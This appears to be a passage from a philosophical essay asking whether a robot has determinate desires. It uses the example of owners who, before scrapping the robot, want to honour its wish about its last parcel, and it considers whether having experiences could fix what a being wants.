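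But people may have moral reasons to care what a system wants, even if they don't need to predict it. Suppose the robot's owners are about to scrap it, and decide out of kindness to do what it would have wanted with its last parcel. On one interpretation they should take the parcel to the door, and on the other they should throw it in the canal. The robot will never find out, so the choice can't affect its behaviour. But if it matters morally whether a system's desires are fulfilled, one of these acts benefits the robot and the other wrongs it, and if there is no fact about what the robot wanted, there is no fact about which act benefits it. We would not accept this about a person. If a dying woman has said what should happen to her house, her executors can't treat following or defying her wishes like a choice between two measurement scales.

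One reply is that only a being's experiences matter morally, so nothing the owners do after scrapping the robot could be good or bad for it. Another is that beings with experiences may have more definite desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention philosophers who hold that what someone believes and wants depends partly on what their experience is like. If that is right, there may be a fact about what a robot with experiences wants even where its behaviour and circuits do not determine it, though its owners might have no way to discover that fact.
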